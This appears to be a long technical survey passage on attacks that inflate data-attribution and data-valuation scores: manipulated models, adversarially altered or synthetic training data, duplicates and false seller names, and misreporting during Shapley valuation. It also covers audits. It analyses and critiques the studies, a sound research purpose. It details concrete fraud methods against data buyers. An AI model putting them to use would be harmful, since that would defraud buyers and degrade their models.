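Yadav and colleagues used a pretrained network, ResNet50, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. The images came from CIFAR-10, Oxford-IIIT Pet (photographs of cats and dogs) and Caltech-101 (objects in 101 categories). They split each test set in half. They computed the influence scores from the first half, which the attacker could see, and measured accuracy on the second.

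For each collection, they picked 50 random training images that were not already in the top k and attacked each one separately. They compared the attack with a simple baseline that trains the model on the target image far more often than on other images.

| | CIFAR-10 | Pet | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 3,680 | 6,941 |
| Accuracy of the honest model (%) | 89.8 | 92.2 | 94.9 |
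| Reached first place, accuracy loss up to 3 points (%) | 64 | 88 | 74 |
| Reached first place, any accuracy loss (%) | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| Reached top 300, accuracy loss up to 3 points (%) | 76 | 88 | 74 |
| Reached top 300, any accuracy loss (%) | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| Baseline reached top 300, accuracy loss up to 3 points (%) | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Baseline reached top 300, any accuracy loss (%) | 0 | 100 | 84 |

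Without the limit on accuracy loss, the best attacks aiming for first place lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10, 5.4 on Pet and 3.8 on Caltech-101. On Pet and Caltech-101, aiming for the top 300 was no easier than aiming for first place, which suggests that an image the attack could promote at all usually reached first place.

With 50 targets, a success rate of 64 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The 85 per cent for Caltech-101 can't be a share of 50 images, so Yadav and colleagues may have used a different number for that dataset. They also report the best result over several radii, learning rates and starting points. A real attacker could do the same, because she can check the ranking before she hands over the model.

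A 3-point loss of accuracy on Caltech-101 would raise the error rate from 5.1 to 8.1 per cent, so the model would make over 50 per cent more mistakes. The bank might not notice if it has never seen the unmanipulated model, but anyone with the same data could train a linear classifier on the same features and find that it is more accurate.

The baseline never got a target into first place. It got every Pet target into the top 300, but accuracy fell by 87.3 points, to about 5 per cent. On Caltech-101, it left the classifier with 1.3 per cent accuracy, roughly chance for 101 categories. Extra training on an example probably works so badly because it reduces the error factor in the influence score. If repeated training raises the probability of the target's correct label from 0.6 to 0.999, this factor falls from 0.4 to 0.001, and the score shrinks with it.

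### What made the attack work

Yadav and colleagues also added the attack's components one at a time, this time trying to get each target into the top ten. Each cell shows the success rates in per cent, first with an accuracy loss of at most 3 points and then without that limit.

| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10 | Pet | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the target's score only | 44 / 64 | 64 / 70 | 52 / 72 |
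| Also lower the scores of the top ten | 60 / 72 | 74 / 74 | 68 / 68 |
| Lower the scores of all examples above the target instead | 60 / 80 | 88 / 88 | 74 / 77 |
| Add several random starting points | 64 / 90 | 88 / 94 | 74 / 85 |

Raising the target's score alone worked worst, probably because the same change in the parameters can also raise competing scores. It also reduced accuracy by 11.7 to 15.9 points in the unlimited case. Lowering only the top ten scores often left the search stuck. The random starting points helped mainly when the parameters could change a lot, because there was more space to search.

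The attack also worked when the influence scores came from the second half of the test set, which the attacker had not used. The target's rank fell on the new images, so the attack succeeded more often when k was large. A secret test set would therefore protect a buyer who pays for the top few hundred records less than one who pays only for the top few.

Images that originally ranked near either end of the list were easier to promote than images in the middle, because their scores changed faster as the parameters moved. An image near the bottom, which would have earned nothing under the unaltered model, could therefore be a better candidate for first place than an average one, so the bribed firm would do well to pick the bureau's most unusual records.

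A colluding bureau would want to promote many records at once. Yadav and colleagues tried this with sets of up to 100 targets and found that success increased with the size of the set and decreased with k. Their definition of success, the share of the targets that reached the top k, doesn't fit these results. With 100 targets and k = 1, that share could not exceed 1 per cent, and for any given model it cannot fall as k grows. The results make more sense if success means the share of the top k places that the targets filled. That is also closer to what the bureau wants, because each place brings in money.

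### A training example that no model can promote

The attack never moved every target to first place. Yadav and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that, for some data sets, no logistic regression could do so.

The proof needs only one feature and one weight, θ. The test set contains one example, with x = 1 and label +1. The training set contains the target, which is identical to the test example, and k copies of a rival with x = −1 and label +1.

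The Hessian is the average of σ(θx)σ(−θx)x² over the training set. This quantity is the same for x = 1 and x = −1, so H = σ(θ)σ(−θ) whatever the number of rivals. Substituting into the formula for logistic regression gives the target's score:

−σ(−θ) · σ(−θ) · 1/H = −σ(−θ)/σ(θ) = −e^(−θ)

Each rival's score is

−σ(−θ) · σ(θ) · (−1)/H = +1

The target's score is negative for every θ, though it can approach zero: it is −7.4 at θ = −2, −1 at θ = 0, and −0.14 at θ = 2. The k rivals always score +1, so the target never reaches the top k.

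Yadav and colleagues use more features, with one further training example for each, but those examples don't affect the comparison. Their expression for the target's score has σ(−θ)σ(θ) instead of the correct σ(−θ)², but the conclusion depends only on the score's sign, which is correct.

The theorem shows that such examples can exist, but not how common they are in real data. The unsuccessful attacks on images may have failed for other reasons. On Pet, for example, the main attack succeeded for only 94 per cent of targets, even though the baseline moved every target into the top 300 and so showed that suitable parameters existed for all of them.

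### Does a high score mean valuable data?

The target in the proof is a correctly labeled copy of the test example. Giving this copy more weight can only improve the prediction for the test example, but the copy always ranks last because the minus sign in the printed formula gives harmful examples the highest scores. Yadav and colleagues, however, treat high-scoring examples as the most valuable.

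The paper's pseudocode doesn't show which sign the experiments used. The routine that computes scores for ranking omits the minus sign, but the routine that prepares the objective for differentiation includes it. Mixing the two would lower the target's rank instead of raising it. The attack mostly succeeded, so the experiments' code probably used one sign throughout.

If Yadav and colleagues left out the minus sign, a high rank meant helpful data and their results apply directly to payments. If they kept it, the attack moved images to the top of a list of harmful data, and a buyer who pays for helpful data would have put those images at the bottom. In either case, they showed that an attacker can control the ranking. An attacker could target the other end of the list just as easily, but the success rates might differ because the most harmful examples may have more extreme scores than the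 most helpful ones.

The theorem still holds after a change of sign if the examples swap roles. The target is then the example with x = −1, and k copies of the example with x = 1 always outrank it. This version suits a payment rule better, because the example that can never earn anything is now one that makes the test prediction worse.

### Scaling the weights to make another model unfair

The second attack has no particular target. Engineers sometimes use influence scores to make a model fairer. In a method that Peizhao Li and Hongfu Liu published in 2022, engineers train a base model, calculate each training example's influence on the model's fairness and test loss, and use these scores to reweight the examples before training the final model on them.

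The choice of weights is an optimization problem:

minimize Σ wᵢ

subject to Σ wᵢ I_fair(zᵢ) = −f, Σ wᵢ I_util(zᵢ) ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1

Here f measures the base model's unfairness, I_fair is the influence on that measure, and I_util is the ordinary influence score. The equation requires the weights' predicted effects to cancel the unfairness, and the first inequality requires that they do so without raising the predicted loss. If the scores are wrong, weights that satisfy the conditions may still produce an unfair model.

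Yadav and colleagues attacked this method by multiplying all the base model's parameters by a positive constant λ. In two-class logistic regression, the predicted class depends only on the sign of θᵀx, so the scaled model predicts the same classes. But scaling changes the predicted probabilities, which the influence scores depend on.

Suppose a model with a single weight θ has two training examples, both labelled +1, with x = 1 and x = 3. For any given test example, their influence scores share the factors that depend on the test example and on the Hessian. The remaining factor, σ(−θx) · x, determines which training example has more influence.

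| Weight | Probability of +1 at x = 1 | Probability of +1 at x = 3 | Relative score at x = 1 | Relative score at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.06 |

At a weight of 1, the model fits the second example so well that this example has only about half the influence of the first. Scaling the weight down to 0.2 gives the model low confidence in both predictions, so the second example's larger input has a greater effect, and its influence rises to more than twice that of the first. The predicted class stays +1 for both examples at both weights.

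The order reverses at θ = ln 2, or about 0.69, where σ(−θ) = 3σ(−3θ), so an attacker needs to reduce the weight by only 31 per cent.

In general, scaling the parameters down towards zero brings every predicted probability close to one half. The error factors are then almost equal, and the ranking depends on the labels and on how similar the inputs are. Scaling the parameters up brings the error factor close to 0 for correctly classified examples and close to 1 for misclassified ones, which then dominate the scores.

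Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on three data sets:

- Adult, which predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute
- Compas, which predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years, with race
- German Credit, which predicts whether a borrower is a good or bad risk, with age

They measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. If a model approves 60 per cent of older applicants and 50 per cent of younger ones, the gap is 10 percentage points.

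The attack made the final models considerably less fair on all three data sets, while their accuracy stayed similar. The largest difference between the gaps with and without the attack was 16 points. The gap sometimes moved up and down as λ changed instead of growing steadily. Yadav and colleagues point out that the attacker needs only one value of λ that works. But to find it, she would have to run the whole reweighting procedure herself or be lucky. The German Credit test set contains only 200 people, so a few changed decisions can move its gap noticeably.

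The sign of the scores matters less here because the attacker isn't trying to reach one end of a ranking. The reweighting method still requires the correct sign, because otherwise its limit on the loss would apply in the wrong direction.

### How much control the attacker needs

Both attacks assume a powerful adversary. In the targeted attack, she has all the training data, controls the training, and ideally knows the test set that will determine the payments. She must also be spending someone else's money, because a bank that both trains the model and pays the bureaus would gain nothing by overpaying one of them, although an employee or an outside valuation firm might. The dishonest seller that Wang and colleagues describe lacks this access and can influence the scores only through the records it supplies.

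Requiring only similar accuracy also gives the attacker more freedom than many buyers would allow. In the scaling example, accuracy stays the same while the probability for the second training example falls from 95 to 65 per cent. A bank that sets interest rates by its model's probabilities would be badly misled by the scaled model, and should notice when actual defaults don't match the predictions.

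Like scaling, a stronger penalty on large parameters shrinks the weights, though not all by the same factor. Even an honest engineer has to choose a strength for that penalty, so the bribed firm could try several and keep the model whose ranking it prefers. Each resulting model would minimize its own training loss, so checking that the parameters are at a minimum would not reveal the manipulation.

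The influence scores of a manipulated model can be correct by the standard of Bae and colleagues' proximal Bregman response function, which doesn't require θ′ to minimize the training loss. For a linear classifier, the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the same as the ordinary one, so the damped influence score at θ′ is exactly the derivative of that function around θ′. The dishonesty is in the choice of model, so the bank can't discover it by checking the influence calculation.

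The scores may have been inaccurate even before the model was altered. The Pet model has about 20 parameters per training image and the Caltech-101 model about 30, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found that ordinary influence functions are often imprecise under these conditions, even for logistic regression. The attack doesn't require accurate scores, since payment depends on the computed score whether or not it predicts the effect of retraining. But a buyer who stopped using such scores because of their inaccuracy would also remove the reason to manipulate them.

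### Deep networks

Yadav and colleagues leave large models to future research, and the 2026 version still covers only logistic regression, including models trained on features from a frozen network. The attack doesn't obviously depend on linearity, because its rewritten objective requires only gradients and products with the Hessian, which are available for any smooth network.

A deep network might even be easier to manipulate in one respect. Networks with the same outputs can have different parameter gradients, so an attacker could change the influence ranking without changing any predicted probability. Comparing probabilities, which exposes a scaled logistic regression, would not detect this change.

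The inverse Hessian would be the main difficulty. For a large network the attacker has to approximate it roughly, so she would be optimizing approximate scores. An auditor who used a different approximation might rank the target nowhere near the top. The attack might therefore work only if the attacker knew in advance exactly how the buyer would calculate the scores.

Some related research covers deep networks but not this attack. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* describes a participant that raises its own attribution by adding synthetic data, without training a misleading model. Li and colleagues calculate the most an influence score could change if the training data shifted slightly. A simple extension of their method to deep networks gives ranges too wide to guarantee anything. Their calculation concerns changes to the data, so even a narrow range would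 not rule out a change to the model.

A dishonest firm may not need an optimization to manipulate influence scores. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) starts from the random variation between training runs on the same data. If influence rankings also vary between runs, the firm could train the network twenty times and deliver the run whose rankings favour its client. Its only dishonest act would be hiding the other nineteen runs, and a record of the chosen run would show nothing unusual.

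Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose attributing the whole distribution of outputs over training runs to the data, instead of the output of a single run. They aimed to improve accuracy, not to prevent fraud. In their experiments, they found training examples that drastically changed the distribution of a result without necessarily changing its average. A payment rule based on many runs would make it harder for the firm to choose a convenient one, but it would probably require much more computation. The bank would also still have to check that the firm reported every run.

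## Manipulating data attribution by altering the training data

A credit bureau that sells training data can try to raise its attribution scores without bribing the valuation firm. It can alter its records before delivery, submit them twice, or divide them between two company names. Even if the buyer trains the model and computes the scores honestly, it may then pay the bureau too much.

### Selling to the same buyer again

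Wang and colleagues assume that an AI developer buys data in rounds and keeps most of it from one round to the next. A seller can therefore use what it learns about the current model to prepare data for the next one. The seller never sees the other sellers' data, the validation cases that determine the payments, the model's weights or anyone's scores.

The developer pays only for the top k examples for each validation case, so the dishonest seller wants to supply as large a share of those examples as possible. In most of the image experiments, the current model had been trained on 10,000 images. Honest sellers then added 900 images and the dishonest seller added 100, or about 1 per cent of the total. With k = 100 and unaltered images, the dishonest seller also supplied about 1 per cent of the paid examples.

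### The Shadow Attack

In the Shadow Attack, the seller knows what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains its models. The seller collects similar data and trains 50 imitation models, called shadow models, each on a random sample of that data plus the 100 images the seller plans to deliver. The technique comes from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

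The shadow models give the seller an estimate of its share before it delivers anything. Maximizing that estimate directly is difficult, because the share is a count and doesn't change smoothly with the pixels. Each change to the images would also require retraining all 50 models. Wang and colleagues therefore maximized the sum of the scores instead of the number of paid places, and they left the shadow models unchanged while they altered the images. They also used a very simple score, the product of two gradients:

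∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(v, θ)

Here z is one of the seller's images and v is a validation case. Apart from its sign, this is the influence score without the inverse Hessian. The seller changes the pixels in ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the sum. The seller doesn't need to know which attribution method the developer uses, as long as images that get a high score on this simple measure also get one from the developer's method.

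### The Outlier Attack

The Outlier Attack needs only the current model's predictions, so a seller who can query the model, for example through a public service, can carry it out without knowing anything about the developer's data or training methods. The seller takes a real image, keeps its correct label, and searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the model less confident in that label. The seller then delivers this adversarial example as training data instead of using it to fool a finished classifier.

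For logistic regression, the search raises and lowers each pixel slightly and estimates the slope of the loss from the two predictions. For most of the networks, it changes one pixel at a time and keeps any change that raises the loss.

Images that are hard for the model to classify tend to have high influence scores because the gradient of the loss on the training example is a factor in every score. In logistic regression, this gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Suppose the model gives an image's correct label a probability of 98 per cent, and the seller's changes lower it to 60 per cent. The probability of the wrong label then rises from 2 to 40 per cent. If the image's similarity to the validation cases stays about the same, all its influence scores become about 20 times as large.

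The image's influence scores grow in both directions, so it appears 20 times as helpful for some validation cases and 20 times as harmful for others. But a top-k rule pays for one end of the ranking and deducts nothing for the other, so the seller profits from the larger spread.

The seller could also raise the loss by mislabeling the image. Wang and colleagues decided against this because attribution methods would probably mark such images as harmful, and a developer can detect wrong labels more easily.

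### Why a high score can survive retraining

The altered image scores highly on the current model, but payment depends on the next one. That model trains on the altered image and may learn to fit it, which would shrink the gradient again. Wang and colleagues address this with a theorem. Suppose the seller replaces one of n training examples with z′, and retraining moves the parameters from θ̂ to θ̂′. Then

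I(z′, z_test; θ̂′) = I(z′, z_test; θ̂) + O(1/n)

Because of the last term, the difference between the two scores shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The same holds for the unaltered examples, so the scores of the seller's competitors also stay roughly the same. The proof shows that retraining moves the parameters by at most 4L/(mn), where L is an upper bound on the size of the gradients and m is the smallest curvature of the loss.

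Estimating a mean from 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates this. Suppose a seller changes the 3 to 7, and the test point is 8. At the old mean of 4, the altered number has an influence score of −12, which makes it very helpful. Retraining moves the mean to 5 and the score to −6. If the data contain each of the original numbers a thousand times and the seller alters a single 3, retraining moves the mean only to 4.001 and the score only to −11.99.

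The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't apply to deep networks. When several examples change, the error term becomes O(k/n), where k is now the number of changed examples. In the main image experiments, 1,000 of the 11,000 images were new, so k/n was about 0.09, and the constant in front of it can be large. The theorem also doesn't prove that altering an image raises its score. The support for that claim comes from the argument about gradients and the experiments.

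### How much the seller gained

The table gives the share after each attack as a percentage of the original share, so 100 means no change. For random noise, the pixels were altered by a similar amount without any search, and the figures are calculated from the reported shares.

| Model and data | Score | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence function | 456 | 644 | 99 |
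| Small network, Digits | Data Shapley | 286 | 195 | – |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | TRAK | 417 | 596 | 104 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 217 | 185 | 132 |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare | TRAK | – | 263 | – |

These figures are ratios, so 456 per cent means that the share became 4.56 times as large, an increase of 356 per cent. The paper's abstract says that the Shadow Attack inflates payments "by at least 200%", but its lowest ratio in the main experiments was 206 per cent, an increase of 106 per cent. That result came from using a smaller network, ResNet-9, to imitate ResNet-18. The first row also seems to contain a misprint, because the shares that Wang and colleagues report for the Shadow Attack imply a ratio of 487 per cent instead of 456.

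The Outlier Attack on logistic regression produced the strongest result in the table. A seller with about 1 per cent of the data collected 6.3 per cent of the money, and the attack put more of the seller's images among the top 100 for 98 per cent of the validation cases.

The evidence for ResNet-18 is weaker. Wang and colleagues say random noise has almost no effect. This is true in the two MNIST settings, but on ResNet-18 noise raised the share from 0.95 to 1.25 per cent. Compared with noise, the Shadow Attack increased the share by 70 per cent and the Outlier Attack by 41 per cent. In another run with 16,000 training images, the Shadow Attack's ratio was only 161.5 per cent, while the Outlier Attack's was 384. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection, the Shadow Attack reached 2,011 per cent. Without margins of error, it is hard to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

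Very high ratios can also be misleading. With 16,000 images, the Shadow Attack on the convolutional network had a ratio of 3,100 per cent. But the seller's unaltered images earned only 0.02 per cent of the money, and the altered ones earned 0.62 per cent, which is almost exactly the seller's share of the data.

Wang and colleagues used influence functions for the logistic regression and for the small network on Digits. The ratios for the small network were 202 per cent for the Shadow Attack and 238 per cent for the Outlier Attack. For deeper networks, they used TRAK, a closely related but different method.

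As in the work of Yadav and colleagues, the printed formula for the influence function gives harmful examples the highest scores, although the text treats high-scoring examples as valuable. The printed formula for Data Shapley has the opposite sign. The Outlier Attack could work at either end of the ranking because it enlarges scores in both directions, but the ratios might differ.

The altered images looked almost unchanged. The text attack is easier to spot, since it replaces 15 characters and the training examples are only 64 characters long.

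### Attacking memorization scores

The attacks so far assume that the buyer has suitable validation cases. A buyer without them could use the memorization score that Feldman and Zhang proposed in 2020, which measures how much a training example helps the model to classify that same example:

mem(zᵢ) = P(model trained with zᵢ labels xᵢ as yᵢ) − P(model trained without zᵢ labels xᵢ as yᵢ)

The probabilities reflect the randomness of training. If 95 per cent of the models trained on an unusual handwritten 7 recognize it, but only 30 per cent of the models trained without it do, its score is 0.65. An ordinary 7, which nearly every model recognizes either way, has a score close to zero.

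Memorization resembles self-influence, but it is measured by training models with and without an example and comparing how often they predict its given label, rather than by taking a derivative of the loss. Unlike an ordinary influence score, it doesn't show whether the example helps the model predict other examples. Even a mislabelled image can score highly, because a model usually reproduces the wrong label only if it has trained on that image.

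Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, raise this score with a simple formula. Their pseudoinverse attack treats an image as a matrix of pixel values, X, and replaces it with

X⁺ / ‖X⁺‖₁

X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which equals the ordinary inverse if X has one and is the nearest substitute otherwise. The denominator keeps the pixel values in a usable range. The attack leaves the label unchanged and, for a colour image, treats each colour separately.

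Inverting the matrix reverses the relative strength of the patterns in the image. For example, a matrix with 100 and 1 on its diagonal becomes one with 0.01 and 1, so the weaker part becomes the stronger one. The seller doesn't need to query the buyer's model or know anything about the rest of the data.

Computing the score properly can require training thousands of models. Do and colleagues trained 100 for each measurement and altered 10, 100 or 1,000 images at a time. The table gives the results for the VGG-11 network.

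| Data set | Average score of unaltered images | Gain, 10 altered | Gain, 100 altered | Gain, 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The gain per image falls as the seller alters more images, perhaps because models learn the strange patterns from the other altered images. But the total gain still grows, and on MNIST it rises from about 6 for 10 images to 200 for 1,000. A seller paid in proportion to the score would therefore want to alter as many images as possible.

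The attack also raised three substitutes for the memorization score that take less compute to calculate. They use the curvature of the loss, the model's confidence during training, and how easy it is to tell that an image was in the training set. None of the experiments tested an attack on influence functions.

Do and colleagues also tried DeepFool, which changes an image just enough to alter the model's prediction, but it hardly affected the memorization scores. A tiny change that fools one trained model may not fool a newly trained one, and an image's memorization score stays low if models trained without it still classify it correctly. The Outlier Attack also uses adversarial examples and succeeds, but it targets a score that measures something different.

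The theory behind the pseudoinverse attack is less convincing than the results. Do and colleagues claim that if an algorithm is accurate enough, some examples must have high memorization scores. But their proof constructs one algorithm with low scores and poor accuracy, which doesn't rule out others with low scores and good accuracy.

They concede that people may see little meaning in the altered images, but argue that checking large data sets by eye is impractical and that odd-looking images can still be useful for training. But a buyer could probably expose this attack by looking only at the highest-scoring images, which would cost the most.

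### Participants who train locally

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to every client, each client trains it on its own data and returns the changes to the weights, and the server averages the changes. Hospitals might use this method because they can't share patient records. Data attribution in this setting scores clients instead of individual examples.

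*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, by Xian Gao and colleagues, attacks a Shapley value that scores each client by how much its changes improve the model in each round. Ten clients each had about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. A client without pictures of ships, for example, can't help the model much with ships, so it may get a low score.

The dishonest client fills such gaps with synthetic images. It has a pretrained decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image. In each round it picks labels that are rare or missing in its own data and adjusts z to minimize

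(1 − cos α) + | ‖g‖ − ‖g†‖ | + classification loss

Here g is the gradient from the synthetic images, g† is a reference for the changes honest clients make, and α is the angle between them. The first term is meant to make the synthetic images move the model in a normal direction, and the second keeps the size of the change normal. The classification loss shapes the images so the model recognizes them as examples of their labels. The client then trains on its real and synthetic images together. Gao and colleagues call this latent optimization.

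Their attacker is supposed to estimate g† from the last two versions of the shared model. But elsewhere they write that they used the median of the honest clients' changes, which a real client couldn't see. If the experiments used that median, the attacker had too much information.

For the main experiments, Gao and colleagues chose the client that ranked last of ten without an attack:

| Data set | Network | Rank after attack | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
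|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 6 | 70.1 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 4 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 6 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| FashionMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 7 | 64.5 | 60.1 |
| FashionMNIST | VGG16 | 5 | 73.2 | 69.6 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 6 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 7 | 75.7 | 77.7 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 6 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

The client's rank improved every time, but the claim that the attack doesn't reduce accuracy is too strong. Accuracy fell in six of the nine settings, by up to 4.4 points, and rose by 7.1 points in the best case. The results don't include the variation between repeated runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

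Choosing the last-ranked client also favoured the attack. When Gao and colleagues varied the starting rank, clients that started high gained little. The attack also worked when the server scored clients by leave-one-out, but they report this for only one combination of data and network. They did not test influence functions.

Attacks on individual examples worked less well in federated learning. Gao and colleagues adapted the Shadow and Outlier Attacks and found that they moved a last-ranked client to 6th and 8th place, compared with 4th for latent optimization. Both older attacks lowered the rank of a client that started in 2nd place. An image with an unusually large gradient may have little effect once the client has combined it with thousands of others and the server has averaged the clients' results.

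### Copies and false names

A seller can also earn more by submitting duplicates, without changing the content of any record. Suppose a developer pays for the top ten examples, and a seller has the examples ranked 1st and 6th. If the seller submits each twice, and retraining hardly changes the scores, the copies push out the examples that ranked 9th and 10th, and the seller is paid for four examples instead of two. Deng and Ma had already tried duplication of this kind.

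Under Shapley payments, a seller can also gain by splitting its data between several names. When n sellers are all needed and one of them already uses k names, Burnat and Davidson calculate that one more name adds this share of the total payment:

(n − 1) / [(n + k − 1)(n + k)]

With two sellers, one of them gains another 1/6 of the total payment by using a second name, 1/12 by adding a third and 1/20 by adding a fourth. If each extra name costs 6 per cent of the total to set up, the seller stops at three names. A registration fee therefore limits this kind of fraud but may not prevent it.

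The Banzhaf value is an alternative to the Shapley value that gives equal weight to every group of other participants. If two sellers are both needed, each has a Banzhaf value of ½, because the other is present in half of the groups. If one seller splits its data between three names, each name adds value only when the other three participants are all present, which happens in one group out of eight. The seller's total falls to ⅜, so splitting seems to be a mistake.

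But Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the money available. After the split, each of the four names has a value of ⅛. If the buyer rescales these values to divide a fixed budget, the seller with three names gets ¾ of it. Burnat and Davidson warn that rescaling can change the result in this way.

They also tested copies and near-copies under false names on synthetic classification tasks. With ordinary Shapley payments, the dishonest provider received 1.74 times its honest payment. Near-copies, such as paraphrases of a text, are harder to catch than exact ones. If a seller divides different records between two names, comparing the records won't help, and the buyer needs other evidence that the names belong to the same company.

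### Misreporting data during valuation

A client can even wait until the model is finished before altering its data. To calculate Shapley values, a server may retrain the model on many combinations of the clients' data. If the data never leave the clients, the server has to trust each client to use the right data in each run. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a client can exploit this.

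They write a client's value as a weighted sum over all the combinations S:

value of client i = Σ βᵢ(S) × v(S)

Here v(S) is the performance of the model trained on S. The client can calculate the weight βᵢ(S), which can be positive or negative. If a combination's weight is positive, the client tries to improve the model, for instance by using more data than the server asked for. If the weight is negative, the client corrupts its data to make the model worse.

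Suppose client A has two blocks of data, a₁ and a₂, and client B has one, b. A model trained on any one block has an accuracy of 60 per cent, on any two 80, and on all three 90. If we count the accuracy with no data as zero, the blocks' Shapley values add up to 60 for A and 30 for B.

The runs on a₁ with b and on a₂ with b each have a weight of −1/6 in A's value, because each is the baseline for measuring what A's other block adds. If A corrupts its block in both runs, so that accuracy is 20 instead of 80, each run adds 10 points to A's value, which rises to 80. The runs on a₁ alone and a₂ alone each have a weight of +1/6. If A also secretly uses both blocks in those runs, it gains another 6.7 points, leaving B with 3.3.

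Zheng and colleagues ran the attack with three clients and 11 or 12 blocks of data. The attacker's Shapley value rose by 139 per cent when the clients had different records with the same columns, by 106 per cent when they had different columns, and by 210 per cent when both differed. Wang and colleagues report ratios instead of increases, so a rise of 106 per cent corresponds to 206 per cent in their results.

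The largest reported increase, 53,265 per cent, was in a leave-one-out score. The score became about 534 times as large, which is less than the four orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's introduction. It started at only about 0.004, so almost any gain would be a large percentage. None of the experiments involved influence functions. This attack would not work in the same form on influence scores, because they are computed from a single trained model without retraining on subsets.

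The false scores can make later models less accurate. When the server used the manipulated Shapley values to choose the best two blocks in the setting with shared columns, the resulting model had an accuracy of 83.5 per cent instead of 89.9.

### When has a supplier cheated?

Changing data to get a particular score is manipulation, but a supplier might reasonably say it has only supplied what the buyer pays for. The attacks differ a lot in how they affect the buyer's model.

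| Attack | Scores tested | Effect on the buyer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and Outlier | Influence functions, TRAK, Data Shapley | Unknown |
| Pseudoinverse | Memorization and substitutes for it | Little change in accuracy |
| Latent optimization | Shapley and leave-one-out values for clients | Accuracy between 4.4 points lower and 7.1 higher |
| Copies and false names | Mainly Shapley | Splitting alone adds no new data |
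| Overvaluation | Shapley, leave-one-out and related values | None, since training is already over |

The client that fills gaps with synthetic images is the easiest to defend. In the setting where accuracy rose from 70.1 to 77.2 per cent, it apparently made the model much better, and the Shapley value is meant to reward such improvements. Engineers often add synthetic data openly, and the other clients might have welcomed it here if they had been told.

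However, the useful information came from the decoder, which had learned from the same kind of images as the task. The server could have used a decoder itself without paying a client. The purpose of the payment matters too. Suppose a group of hospitals pays its members for helping a model recognize a rare disease, and one hospital invents patients who have it. The others would object even if the model's measured accuracy improved, because they meant to pay for finding and recording real cases. They might also worry that the invented records are wrong in ways their tests don't reveal.

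The client cannot use this defence in cases where accuracy fell. On FashionMNIST with WRN-28-10, the client rose from 10th to 7th place while the model's accuracy fell by 4.4 points, so the server would have paid the client more for a worse model.

Accuracy alone is still a poor test of honesty, because the hospital with invented patients would pass and a supplier whose genuine records happened to make the model worse would fail. A better test is whether the supplier concealed something that would have changed what the buyer was willing to pay. A bureau that secretly uses two names fails this test, as does a client that corrupts its data during valuation. A supplier that looks for rare, difficult and genuine cases because they pay well passes, even though it also wants a high score.

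The Outlier Attack is harder to judge. Adversarial examples with correct labels can make a model more robust, and some developers train on them deliberately. Wang and colleagues measured the payments but not whether the developer's model improved, so the altered images may have had some value. But a developer who wanted such images could make them from unaltered ones, and probably wouldn't knowingly pay a seller six times as much to do it. A contract that specifies whether suppliers may alter, copy or generate data would settle many of these cases in advance.

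## Detecting and preventing manipulated data attribution

A bank that distrusts its valuation firm can check the reported scores, the model behind them, or the training run that produced the model. It needs other defences against a credit bureau that alters or copies its records, because these checks don't reveal the fraud when an honest firm computes the scores correctly from manipulated data.

### Invented scores

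The crudest fraud is to train an honest model and then report false scores. Yadav and colleagues set this attack aside because they believed an auditor could catch it using only test examples of her own. Their audit relies on the form of the influence function. For training example i, the score for a test point with gradient g is

score = g · cᵢ, where cᵢ = −H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

The vector cᵢ is the same for every test point. If the model has p parameters, cᵢ has p unknown entries, and the scores for p suitable test points determine it. The auditor knows the model, so she can calculate g for any test point. She submits p test points, solves for the vectors, and uses them to predict the scores for another p test points. If any reported score differs from her prediction, she concludes that the firm is dishonest.

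Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 involves only one parameter, so a test point's scores are proportional to its gradient. A test point at 1 has a gradient of 3, and its unmanipulated scores are −9, −6, −3 and 18. A test point at 3 has a gradient of 1, so its scores must be one third of those, or −3, −2, −1 and 6. A firm that reported the first set of scores for both test points would fail this check.

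But suppose the firm swaps training examples 1 and 3. It reports −3, −6, −9 and 18 for the first test point and −1, −2, −3 and 6 for the second. These scores are false, yet each is still the gradient times a fixed number, so the firm passes. More generally, the firm can invent any vectors cᵢ and answer every query with g · cᵢ. The auditor then recovers the invented vectors and finds them consistent. Yadav and colleagues prove that an honest firm passes the audit but only assert that a dishonest one fails.

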